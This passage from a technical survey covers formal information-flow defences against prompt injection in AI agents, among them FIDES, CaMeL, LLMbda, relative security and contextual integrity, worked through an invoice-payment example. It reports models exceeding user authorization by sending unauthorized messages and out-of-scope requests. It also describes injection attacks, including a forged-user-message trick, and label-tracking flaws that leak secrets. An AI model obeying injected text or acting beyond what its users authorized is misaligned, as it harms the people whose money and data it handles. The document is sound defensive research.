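For integrity, the 2025 FIDES paper gives the check on each call but no separate theorem. The formal property in the paper, explicit secrecy, concerns confidentiality. Take one path through the loop, meaning a particular sequence of steps, and let g be its combined effect on the stored data. Write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if two data stores agree on every public variable. Explicit secrecy requires, for every such path:

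d₁ =ₗ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

On a fixed path, changing the secrets never changes the public data, so the assistant could not copy the firm's bank balance into a message to a supplier. But explicit secrecy ignores implicit flows, so the choice of path could still reveal something about the balance. Costa and colleagues accept this because they consider full noninterference too restrictive. In their loop, it would effectively forbid any tool that writes public data once another tool may have read a secret.

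The FIDES paper also assumes that the model is a deterministic function. The definition of explicit secrecy needs this because g has to be the single effect of each starting point, and a model that samples its words could produce several effects from the same starting point. The appendix gives the definitions and one lemma about the loop's steps, but not a full proof for the labelled loop. Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for one fixed agent loop, but explicit secrecy fits that description only loosely because it applies noninterference to each path separately.

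The experiments are from 2025 and mostly used GPT-4o, now an old model. On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks, and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its checks turned off. With the checks on, the count was zero after Costa and colleagues reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand. They did not count attacks that the monitor had blocked or some actions that the policy permits, such as Slack messages without links, so the zero means only that no attack broke the policy.

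The checks had a large cost in completed tasks, although hiding results recovered part of it in three of the four settings:

| Tasks completed without attacks, GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

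FIDES did worse on travel because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, and hiding the data brought little benefit since the policy allowed many of the travel tools even in an untrusted context. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers can use FIDES in the company's Agent Framework.

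### f-secure and CaMeL

An earlier system, f-secure, published by Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao in 2024, came with a proof. In f-secure, an isolated planner writes a structured plan from trusted data, and untrusted components carry out and refine the plan. Garby and colleagues describe the proven property as a form of noninterference for that one architecture. But Costa and colleagues report that the practical version lets untrusted data affect the plans through implicit flows, so the proof does not fully apply to the software.

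CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is more flexible. Its privileged model writes a program for the user's task. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels on its values and checks a policy at the tool calls, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted data. Tests on AgentDojo supported the design, but the label tracking was not proved sound. According to Garby and colleagues, Debenedetti and colleagues called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

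Garby and colleagues found several flaws in CaMeL's label tracking. One is a classic problem from the 1970s. Their example leaks a bank balance, but the same trick works for integrity:

```
hold = true
tmp  = true
if the email mentions a new bank:   tmp = false     (tmp becomes U)
if tmp:                             hold = false    (skipped, so hold stays T)
if hold:                            cancel the payment
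```

CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. If the email mentions a new bank, the program skips the line that changes `hold`, so `hold` remains true and trusted. Otherwise the program sets `hold` to false, and `hold` again ends up trusted. An outsider therefore controls the value of `hold`, which is labeled T in both cases.

A second flaw is in the ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter, which has the model try again when a program fails. Each attempt starts with clean labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it, and an attacker who can trigger enough attempts can recover the whole secret. A third flaw was that inserting an untrusted value into a text template made the result trusted.

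These flaws are mistakes in one implementation and don't undermine the idea of tracking labels. A soundness proof would rule out mistakes of this kind, which testing on AgentDojo did not expose.

### A language with labelled conversations

LLMbda is a small programming language in which Garby and colleagues write agents and prove theorems about them. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language made of functions, with labels and with commands for managing conversations. A program always has a current conversation, which has its own label.

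| Command | What it does | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| `send` | Adds a message to the conversation | The conversation's label becomes the join of its old label and the message's |
| `recv` | Samples a response from the model and runs any code in it | The result carries at least the conversation's label |
| `fork` | Runs an expression on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original | The original keeps its label, and the result keeps its own |
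| `clear` | Empties the conversation | The label drops as far as the current step allows |
| `assert` | Stops the program unless a value's label may flow to a given level | The value's label does not change |

FIDES and CaMeL build the split between a planning model and a quarantined model into their architecture. In LLMbda, the programmer creates it with `fork` and `clear`. For the invoice, the labels change as follows:

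```
main conversation: the manager's request             T
   fork and clear: an empty conversation             T
   send "Find the total in this email: ..."          T ⊔ U = U
   recv the answer                                   U
main conversation, restored after the fork           T
total = £1,200                                       U
account = approved_list["Harrow Paper"]              T
```

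The payment tool can use `assert` to require a trusted account. The total stays untrusted after it leaves the fork, so the tool's policy must state whether an untrusted amount is acceptable.

To catch implicit flows, LLMbda also keeps a program-counter label, which records what influenced the program's path to the current step. The label starts at T and becomes U inside a branch that the program takes because of an email, so everything computed in that branch is also labeled U. While code returned by the model runs, the program counter takes the conversation's label. Code from a model that has read a stranger's email therefore cannot produce a trusted value unless the program deliberately relabels one.

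The program counter also restricts changes to the conversation. Suppose a program tells the planning model to hold the payment if the email mentions a new bank. If the email does mention one, LLMbda stops the program from adding that message, because the conversation is trusted and the program counter is U. Raising the conversation's label to U when the message is added would not be enough. If the email didn't mention a new bank, the program would skip the message and the conversation would stay at T, even though the message's absence depends on the email, which is a form of the flaw CaMeL has with `hold`.

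### Comparing runs that may not finish

Stopping the program closes that channel but leaves a smaller one, because the email now determines whether the program finishes. Garby and colleagues prove a termination-insensitive property, under which untrusted inputs may affect whether a run finishes but may not otherwise affect its trusted results. A run that fails an `assert` counts as unfinished.

The theorem assumes two starting points that look the same to an observer at some level m. For integrity, the observer sees only trusted values. Two programs are indistinguishable, written e₀ ~ₘ e₁, if they match everywhere except inside values labeled U. Two conversations are indistinguishable if they are identical or if both are labeled U. The assistant with one mailbox is therefore indistinguishable from the same assistant with another, provided all the emails are labeled U.

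Because model responses are random, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. LLMbda gives each outcome a probability by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences of model responses that lead to it. The outcome probabilities form a subdistribution, which means they may add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the run doesn't finish. Outcomes that look alike to the observer count as one.

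These invented figures show what the observer might see with three different emails:

| Outcome | Email A | Email B | Email C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the approved account | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ask the manager | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Run does not finish | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The assistant's behavior with emails A and B is consistent with a program in which a planner that hasn't read the mail chooses whether to pay or ask the manager, and email B then stops a third of the payments. With email C, the assistant asks the manager more often, so the email has influenced that choice.

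Comparing only the runs that finish, as Garby and colleagues first tried, gives the wrong answer for email B. Payments make up 0.60 / 0.70, or about 86%, of the finished runs with email B, compared with 90% with email A, although neither email affected the planner's choice.

They instead use a condition called compatibility. Two subdistributions μ and ν are compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if some third subdistribution ω gives every outcome at least as much probability as both μ and ν do. The smallest candidate for ω gives each outcome the larger of its two probabilities, so μ and ν are compatible exactly when these larger probabilities add up to at most 1. The sum is 0.90 + 0.10 = 1 for A and B, which are therefore compatible, and 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.30 for A and C, which are not.

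The theorem can now be written in one line. For every level m:

C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁ implies ⟦C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

C₀ and C₁ are the conversations, e₀ and e₁ are the programs, and the double brackets stand for the subdistribution that the observer sees. Both runs must start with the same program-counter label. The theorem holds for every LLMbda program that does not relabel data, including agents that write and run their own code. It holds at every level, so it covers confidentiality as well as integrity.

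Garby and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the observer's view can change. Let Δ be the total variation distance, counting only finished outcomes, and let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that the two runs don't finish. Then:

Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

For A and B, both sides equal 0.15. For A and C, Δ is 0.30 but the right-hand side is 0. The limit is equivalent to compatibility, because the larger probabilities always add up to 1 + Δ − (d₁ + d₂) / 2.

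If both runs always finish, Δ must be 0, which is the exact probabilistic noninterference of the previous section. If the assistant always finishes with an honest mailbox, ω cannot exceed the honest distribution, so no other mailbox can make any trusted outcome more likely. If the tool requires both the choice to pay and the account to be trusted, a stranger can stop some payments but cannot create a new one or redirect one to another account.

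This guarantee applies to a single run, so putting an LLMbda agent inside an ordinary script that restarted it after every failure would recreate the second flaw in CaMeL.

### How the proof works

The proof has to find a suitable ω for any program and any pair of mailboxes. To do this, Garby and colleagues define a second way to run programs, which they call the skipping semantics. It follows the normal rules while everything is visible to the observer, but skips any computation that comes to depend on a hidden label and returns an empty value instead.

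For the invoice, the skipping version never computes anything from the email. Three facts then complete the proof:

1. The skipping version gives every outcome the observer can see at least as much probability as the normal version does, because a skipped computation cannot run forever or fail a check.
2. It gives the same result for both mailboxes, because it never uses their contents.
3. Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

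If μ₀ and μ₁ are the normal results with the two mailboxes, and ω₀ and ω₁ are the skipping results, then:

μ₀ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ μ₁

So ω₀ is the subdistribution that compatibility requires. The idea comes from Smith and Alpízar, who proved a similar result for a simple language by deleting the hidden parts of a program before running it. That isn't possible when a model writes some of the code during the run, so Garby and colleagues skip those parts as the program runs.

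The proofs are checked in Lean, and the theorems are about the actual interpreter that calls the model. This addresses the gap between proof and software that affected f-secure. The one remaining assumption about the model is that it draws each response independently from a distribution that depends only on the conversation it receives. A model service that remembered earlier calls would break this assumption, because text from a forked conversation could then influence the main one.

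### The banking test

Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent called Randori on the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 user tasks and 9 injections. For each of three models, they ran every task three times without attacks (48 runs) and every combination of task and injection three times (432 runs), for a total of 1,296 attacked runs.

Label tracking shaped the agent's design. A planning model often needs several attempts to write working code, but an error message from a run on real data may contain untrusted text, which would make the next attempt untrusted too. Randori therefore tests its code on an artificial bank account until it works, and only then runs it on the real data.

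They also ran CaMeL on two of the models, with its policy checks on and off. Randori's checks were always on.

| Tasks completed | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 | GPT-5.2, attacked | MiMo-v2.5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | 75.0% | 64.6% | 65.0% | 59.5% |
| CaMeL, checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 30.0% | 41.5% |

On the third model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75.0% of the tasks when there were no attacks. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so the test can't distinguish Randori from CaMeL run without checks. CaMeL's figures under attack cover only the runs that finished.

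Randori's large advantage over CaMeL with checks comes partly from factors other than the theorem. Randori enforced only a subset of CaMeL's policies. Its planner could also relabel some untrusted data as trusted, and it completed fewer tasks when Garby and colleagues removed that permission. The comparison therefore shows that an agent can do useful work on a verified interpreter, but it doesn't show that verification makes an agent more capable.

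Two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 and both on the same combination of task and injection. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent relabelled the contents as trusted and paid. An attack on the same task also succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, where Debenedetti and colleagues considered it outside their threat model.

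Most of the other attacks were easy to stop. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool or file that the code for the user's task would never use, so an agent that planned before reading untrusted data would normally resist it without label checks. The other 47 combinations test the labels more directly, and Randori resisted the attack in 421 of 423 runs on them. Even a perfect score on 47 combinations would only support a resistance rate of at least 92.4%, at 95% confidence, so the theorem gives much stronger evidence for the cases it covers.

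Planning first did not always protect CaMeL when its checks were off. In two runs, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a program with a branch for each available tool. The planner never read the file, but the file's contents determined which tools ran.

### Correct proofs and wrong payments

All these guarantees depend on labels that a person or a tool assigned. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) claims that information-flow policies eliminate prompt injection when the data has appropriate labels and the policies are correct. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. That gives a clear baseline, but a firm setting up an assistant has no list of the attacks it will face. LLMbda treats unlabelled data as trusted and public, so a developer who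 forgets to label a source gets no warning.

Labels can also be wrong in less obvious ways. Suppose an email tool marks each message body as untrusted but the list of messages as trusted. FIDES would hide the bodies but still show the planner one set of variable names per email. A stranger could then change the trusted context by sending another email, even though none of its text would appear there. To prevent this, the tool would have to mark the list as untrusted too.

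A correct label doesn't settle what a policy should allow. If the payment tool accepts an untrusted amount, the £2,100 payment satisfies the policy and the theorem still holds. In a similar example from Costa and colleagues, the assistant sends a coworker a summary written by a quarantined model. A malicious email could instruct that model to write an empty summary, and the assistant would send it, because the policy restricts who receives the message but not what it contains. Requiring trusted content would block the attack, but also every accurate summary of an untrusted email.

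The model can also make mistakes that no attacker caused. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises developers to assume that a model's error could cause any action the agent can take for its user. In one FIDES test, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the dates and amounts, but the description of the untrusted transaction was hidden in a variable. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The context was still trusted, so the policy allowed the change. Similarly, if the approved list contained both Harrow Paper and Harrow Packaging, the planner could pick the wrong one and send £1,200 to a supplier the firm didn't owe, even if every label was correct and no email had influenced the choice.

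## Which definitions allow useful influence but exclude injection?

Strict noninterference rules out any assistant that reports what an email contains. Five definitions from 2026 are meant to separate the influence an assistant needs from the influence an attacker should not have. Each depends on something someone must supply from outside.

| Definition | Influence it allows | What it needs from outside | Who supplies it |
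|---|---|---|---|
| Relative security | Disclosures that an attacker could also get from an agent that never obeys untrusted text | A reference agent | The planner, which writes the plan that the reference runs |
| Noninterference with permitted leakage | Anything that doesn't change the chance of a listed violation | A policy listing violations and permitted information | The application's developer |
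| Single-execution properties | Untrusted instructions that lead to actions serving the task | Five ideal oracles | Nobody yet, although models can approximate them |
| Judgment integrity | Text that changes the correct answer | A notion of relevance | Whoever knows the correct answer |
| Contextual integrity | Flows that fit the norms of their setting | The norms | The user, the organisation or wider custom |

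### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol takes the idea of relative security from research on processors. A modern processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early, and attacks such as Spectre exploit this to read secrets. A program is relatively secure if everything it leaks on such a processor also leaks when its instructions run strictly in order.

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, makes the same comparison for agents that plan before they read. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan, and a runtime monitor checks every tool call and every read of untrusted text. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. It still does the work in the plan, such as summarising an email. The real agent is relatively secure if the following holds for every two sets of secrets σ₁ and σ₂:

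```
if    some attacker text makes the real agent's visible actions differ between σ₁ and σ₂
then  some attacker text makes the reference agent's visible actions differ between σ₁ and σ₂
```

The two attacker texts don't have to be the same. In an example called Meeting Reply, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails the instruction "send your calendar" without asking for a meeting, and the agent obeys. The attacker could have obtained the calendar from the reference agent with a genuine meeting request, so the agent is relatively secure against this injection. In Reset Code, the agent also holds a private reset code, and the injection tells it to include the code in its reply. No email makes the reference agent send the code, so relative security fails.

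Declassification policies also permit some disclosure, but someone has to write a policy for each task. Relative security instead takes the permitted disclosures from the plan.

Dongol lets the attacker choose the model's behaviour through two functions, to cover whatever a language model might do. The parser determines whether the model treats untrusted text as an instruction, and which tool call it then makes. The call's arguments can depend on everything in the agent's memory, including secrets. The oracle determines at each step whether the model obeys something it has read. Its schedule is fixed in advance, so the proofs don't cover a model that obeys at different steps depending on a secret.

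Spotlighting relies on the model to respect the marks on untrusted text, but in this worst case the attacker can choose a parser that ignores them. Dongol therefore proves that spotlighting fails for every marking that preserves the text's content. The proof doesn't show how much the marks help with a real model, which may respect them most of the time.

### Revoking tools and approving calls

Dongol also proves a general theorem about revoking tools. Suppose that when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. The agent is then relatively secure for every plan, every oracle, and every parser whose instructions use only the revoked tools. The monitor silently refuses each injected call, so the attacker sees only what the reference agent would have done.

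When an agent gives up its sending tool matters because the model can obey an email at any point after reading it. If the agent reads an email and then a secret before giving up the tool, an injected call can leak the secret while the agent still has the tool. Giving up the tool before reading the secret is still too late if the agent's memory already holds something private.

The theorem assumes each injection makes a single call. An injection that could overwrite the plan's variables might put a secret into a message the plan was going to send anyway. The theorem also assumes the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing.

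For the invoice, this rule would revoke the payment tool as soon as the assistant opened Harrow Paper's email, so neither the stranger nor Harrow Paper would be paid. The comparison doesn't show this loss because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't pay either. A monitor that refused every call would also pass the comparison, so a developer has to measure completed tasks separately.

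The manager's approval lets the assistant use a tool after it has read the email, but the protection depends on what she approves. If she approves one use of the payment tool, the model can follow the stranger's email and make the injected payment first. That uses up her approval, so the monitor refuses the planned payment to Harrow Paper. If she approves exactly £1,200 to the account on the approved list, an injected call can succeed only by making that same payment.

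Dongol's example concerns approved email replies. If the monitor allows only the exact calls Alice has approved, the recipient eventually gets every approved reply and nothing else, provided the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever. An attacker who can measure timing may still learn something. If an injection tells the agent to send a private value that happens to equal the reply Alice has just approved, the monitor allows the injected call and the reply arrives one step early, which reveals the match.

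### Payments that leak nothing

Relative security doesn't cover hijacking that leaks no secrets. Suppose the assistant's plan is to read the invoice, look up the account and pay, and the monitor never revokes the payment tool. A stranger's email makes the model send £1,200 to the stranger's account. The stranger receives the same £1,200 whatever the firm's secrets are, so the payment reveals none of them and the assistant still satisfies the definition. If the email asked for the firm's entire bank balance instead, the amount would reveal the balance and the assistant would fail.

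Dongol also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, like the basic loop in the first section, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to run.

One could test actions similarly, though PlanTERS doesn't, by asking whether any email could get the reference agent to make the same payment. No email would make it pay an account that isn't on the approved list, so the stranger's attack would fail the test. The £2,100 invoice would pass, because the reference agent would copy the total too.

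Even for leaks, the basic definition can be too permissive. Suppose the reference agent lets an outsider guess a four-digit code and answers yes or no, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole code. The outsider can distinguish any two codes in the reference agent by guessing one of them. The real agent therefore counts as relatively secure, although it reveals in one message what might take thousands of guesses with the reference agent.

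Dongol answers this with a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the reference agent's input can depend on the attacker's text but not on the secrets. One fixed guess can't distinguish every pair of codes, so the agent that sends the whole code no longer satisfies the definition. The theorem about revoking tools also holds for this version.

If the plan sends a secret to the attacker by design, an injection that sends the same secret by another route is acceptable. Revoking the tool that the plan uses stops the reference agent from disclosing the secret, so removing a tool can make a secure agent insecure.

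### Listing what must not happen

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, start from a list of violations, which can include hijacked actions as well as leaks. Let Bad(Y) mean that the agent's output Y is a violation, and let L(O) be the information that the agent may use from untrusted text O. For every text O that an attacker could feasibly produce, they compare it with a harmless text O₀ and require:

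| P(Bad(Y) given O) − P(Bad(Y) given O₀) | ≤ ε   whenever L(O) = L(O₀)

ε is the largest change allowed. For the invoice, Bad could mean paying an account that isn't on the approved list, and L could be the invoice total. In the earlier example with two mailboxes, the stranger's notice produced a total variation distance of 0.25, but the difference here is only 0.029 because asking the manager more often isn't a violation. If the assistant learned to ask every time it saw such a notice, the difference would fall to 0.001.

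Whether the £2,100 invoice counts as an injection depends on the policy. If L includes the total, a £2,100 invoice is never compared with a £1,200 one. A developer who wants to catch the inflated invoice has to leave the total out of L and add "paying more than the firm owes" to the violations. A payment of the correct amount still passes, but applying this policy requires knowing what the firm owes.

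An assistant that paid strangers half the time, regardless of what was in the mailbox, would satisfy the condition with ε = 0. Alpay and Alpay offer a stronger test, which compares the real agent with an ideal system that receives only the permitted information. If the ideal system never commits a violation, the difference between the two is the real agent's violation rate, so this assistant fails.

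Their benchmark tests a much narrower property than the definition. It plants exact markers in untrusted text and counts a violation when a marker or a forbidden action appears in the output, so it misses a paraphrased secret. The tests used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 48 attacked runs for each defence. The models committed violations in 18 runs without a defence and in 21 when delimiters marked the untrusted text as data, a difference too small to show that delimiters increase violations. A combination of defences had no violations, but this was almost guaranteed because it removed every marker before the model saw the text, and a model is unlikely to invent the marker.

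### Judging a single run

The definitions so far compare an agent's behaviour under different inputs. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluates each action in a single run. It assumes five oracles, ideal functions that always return the correct answer. One identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for the action, and another identifies where those inputs came from. The other three extract the user's objective, determine whether the run so far serves it, and determine whether the next action does.

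An action is secure if it satisfies four properties:

```
task alignment        the objective is allowed, and the run so far serves it
action alignment      the action serves the objective
source authorization  every source of instructions is authenticated,
                      or the action serves the objective
data isolation        every data flow has permission
```

Indirect prompt injection occurs when an instruction from an unauthenticated source causes an action that doesn't serve the user's objective. If the user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, "bake at 350°F" isn't an injection, because baking serves that objective. The definition also allows paying Harrow Paper £1,200, for the same reason.

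The formula from Siu and colleagues may not exclude the payment to the stranger. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and a recipe site includes the text "use payment method ending in 9876". They judge that the purchase serves the objective but call it a violation of source authorization, because only the user should choose the payment method. Their formula doesn't capture this violation. It already requires the action to serve the objective, and any such action also meets the source condition, so that condition can never reject anything on its own. An oracle that judged the invoice as leniently as the recipe would find that paying the bill serves the manager's request, even if the money went to the stranger.

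A rule about individual arguments avoids this problem. Under the rule in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), untrusted text can set a protected field of a tool call only after trusted code has validated the value for that field. The decision to make the call must be authorized separately. A firm could accept the total from Harrow Paper's email after checking it against the ledger, but never an account number from the email. The stranger's notice would fail whether or not the payment leaked anything. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim noninterference for the model itself, and whoever writes the policy has to classify every field correctly. In 400 test episodes with a coding agent, no unauthorized field, effect or call got through, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely.

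Judging a single run also doesn't remove the need for a second one. Siu and colleagues treat an input as an instruction if it caused the action, and establishing that requires knowing what the model would have done without the input. Their definition leaves this comparison to an oracle. Dongol avoids the difficulty because relative security compares the agent with a reference, without having to identify which input acted as an instruction.

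Nobody can build these oracles exactly. Siu and colleagues defend the definition by noting that ideal functions are standard in cryptography, where they specify what a real protocol should achieve. Here, the oracles help explain what each defence approximates. Siu and colleagues treat an injection detector and a tool filter as approximate checks that inputs or calls fit the task. In AgentDojo's results, these two defences reduced successful attacks by 86% and 88% respectively, while marking untrusted text or repeating the user's prompt reduced them by at most 28%. But the detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

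Even perfect oracles would miss some harmful sequences of individually acceptable calls that Cordon was designed to stop, such as copying a sensitive file into a repository and later making the whole repository readable by everyone. Siu and colleagues found that the attacks in 87 papers fit their four properties, but they don't claim the list of properties is complete.

### Ignoring only what is irrelevant

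Judgment integrity, which Qu and colleagues propose alongside three other properties, applies invariance to decisions instead of tool calls. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. If an attacker adds text δ to the data, the requirement is:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)   for every task-irrelevant δ

A change is task-irrelevant if a correct reasoner would give the same answer with or without it. The main example is an agent that reviews scientific papers, one of which contains a sentence its author inserted to claim that leading experts consider it the best work in its field. The claim adds nothing to the paper's technical content, so the review score should stay the same.

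Judgment integrity covers attacks that labels on tool calls can't catch. An inflated review score may be the kind of output the user asked for, in the right place, with no forbidden call. None of the 11 defences that Qu and colleagues compared guarantees judgment integrity. They give CaMeL full marks for protecting instructions and data flows but none for judgment, because an agent can't hide a paper from the model that has to review it.

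The correct invoice payment is £1,200 to the approved account, whether or not the stranger's notice is in the mailbox. If the manager wants that payment made, the notice is irrelevant and must not change the decision. Whether changing the total to £2,100 is relevant depends on which sum she authorized, and the definition can't determine that.

The equation doesn't restrict what the assistant does when the attacker's text changes the correct answer. Suppose a correct reasoner would respond to the stranger's notice by asking the manager about possible fraud. The notice is then relevant, so the assistant could pay the stranger without violating judgment integrity. Closing this gap would require the assistant to decide correctly after relevant changes too, which is a demand for accuracy.

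Qu and colleagues anticipate the objection that the property is too vague. They accept that it is harder to formalise than rules about tool calls, but argue that leaving it out would hide a real weakness in current defences. Their argument works well for testing, because a researcher who adds empty praise to a paper and checks the score already knows that the praise is irrelevant. It works less well for a monitor, which would need the correct answer to decide whether a change was relevant, and would hardly need the agent's answer if it already had the correct one.

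They also accept that no current system can fully satisfy their properties, and compare these to the correctness properties that software verifiers define before they can prove them for large programs. But an agent that gave every paper the same score would pass, like the assistant that paid every supplier £5,000, so a test also has to measure whether the decisions are good.

### Norms, and whether agents must always be vulnerable

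Contextual integrity is Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. A patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to an employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosures to actions and define prompt injection as a violation of these norms. They describe each flow by five parameters, which for the stranger's notice are:

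| Parameter | In the stranger's notice |
|---|---|
| Sender | A stranger posing as Harrow Paper |
| Receiver | The holder of the new account |
| Subject | The firm and Harrow Paper, whose money is at stake |
| Information type | A change of bank details, leading to a payment |
| Transmission principle | The authority claimed for the change |

A firm might let suppliers state their prices by email but accept new bank details only after calling the supplier on a known number. Under these norms, the £1,200 invoice is appropriate but the stranger's notice is not. The account also handles the signed email from the second section, which gave a correct price and asked for a monthly order, because different norms apply to the price and the request even though they came from the same sender.

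The padded invoice violates the norm that suppliers bill only for what they delivered, so the definition classifies it correctly. But an assistant can't apply the definition if it doesn't know what the supplier delivered.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build their argument for lasting vulnerability on this problem. Suppose Harrow Paper really has changed banks in one world, and a stranger has written an identical notice in another. Everything the assistant can observe, including the results of its checks, is the same in both. It must then pay the new account with the same probability p in both worlds:

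```
chance of paying the stranger              = p
chance of refusing the genuine new account = 1 − p
sum of the two errors                      = 1
```

If the assistant pays 10% of the time, the attack works 10% of the time and a genuine change fails 90% of the time. When genuine and forged records look identical, the earlier limit on judging text of unknown authorship gives the same result.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that agents must always be vulnerable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that the theorem applies only where such a pair of worlds exists, and that better verification can separate the two. A call to Harrow Paper's known number would do so here. They also argue informally that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each kind of check covers only some of them. But the firm only has to check the facts that would authorize a protected action, and an approved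 list does that for payments however inventive the email is. Their argument is stronger for actions such as sending free text, where no list covers everything that could go wrong.

The two errors also differ in severity. With p = 0, the stranger never gets paid, and a supplier that really has changed banks waits for a phone call. For a £1,200 payment, most firms would accept that delay.

Their main experiment doesn't test the theorem either. An attacking model rewrote emails to make an assistant send a reply that its user hadn't authorized. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it inside the email. A model reading one long context may confuse that quotation with the user's own words, but the surrounding program can identify the channel each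 message came through. The world where the user wrote the message is therefore distinguishable from the world where the attacker forged it, and the assistant failed because it didn't use the channel information.

Other experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support the weaker claim that models often apply norms badly. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined an authorized internal task with a request to send an unauthorized message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

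Training a model to resist injected instructions doesn't necessarily teach it to stay within what the user authorized. When the user had authorized only reading, and an email falsely claimed permission for a reply, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply 54.0% of the time. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injections, sent one 88.2% of the time. The false claims explain little of this, because the rates for neutral emails were almost as high, at 49.8% and 85.1%. The main failure in both models was exceeding what the user had authorized.

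Users rarely spell out every limit, so an assistant often has to infer the norms from what it has done for them before. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 300 scenarios in which a user allowed someone to make certain requests, and that person later made one outside the agreed scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of the out-of-scope requests without a history of legitimate requests and 7.0% with one. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell only from 36.2% to 24.5%. Relying on history also creates a new risk, because an attacker who can shape the early exchanges can shift what the assistant later accepts as normal.

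## Who are the principals when users, developers, tools and web pages share one context?

A firm that accepts prices from Harrow Paper by email, but not new bank details, has to know which text Harrow Paper wrote. The labels T and U don't record that. They also require someone to decide for everyone what counts as trusted, but the software developer, tool vendor, supplier and firm whose text shares the assistant's context have different interests. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, designed labels for systems like this, where participants distrust one another and no central authority can set policy for them all. Their main concern was downloaded software, such as Java applets, that might leak the private data it handled.

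### Owners and their policies

A principal in this model is a user, group or role that can own data and hold authority. Each running program has the authority of some set of principals, possibly none. One principal can act for another. If p acts for q, written p ≽ q, then p has all of q's powers. The relation is transitive, so if the office manager acts for the accounts department and the department acts for the firm, she acts for the firm. Adding p ≽ q requires q's authority but not p's, because only q grants any powers.

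A label is a set of policies, each with an owner and the readers that owner permits. *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov's longer paper from 2000, gives the example of Bob, who prepares his tax return with a program called WebTax. Bob wants to keep his finances private, and WebTax's publisher, Preparer, wants to protect its database of tax-saving methods.

```
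Bob's tax data                 {Bob: Bob}
Preparer's database            {Preparer: Preparer}
anything computed from both    {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}
```

The join of two labels is the union of their policies, and a reader needs permission under every policy. So at first nobody can read the finished tax form. WebTax runs with Preparer's authority, so it can remove Preparer's policy from the form, which leaves {Bob: Bob}. It can't remove Bob's policy, so it can't release his data to anyone else. A trusted compiler checks the labels before the program runs, so Bob doesn't have to read its code to be sure of this.

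Keeping the policies separate matters here because a label with one list of owners and one list of readers they all allow would have an empty reader list. After Preparer withdrew its objection, the label would not show which readers Bob had allowed.

A program may copy a value into a place with a different label only if the new label is at least as strict. Let o(I) be the owner of a policy I, and R(I) its readers, including everyone who can act for a listed reader. The rule is:

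L₁ ⊑ L₂   if for every policy I in L₁, some policy J in L₂ has o(J) ≽ o(I) and R(J) ⊆ R(I)

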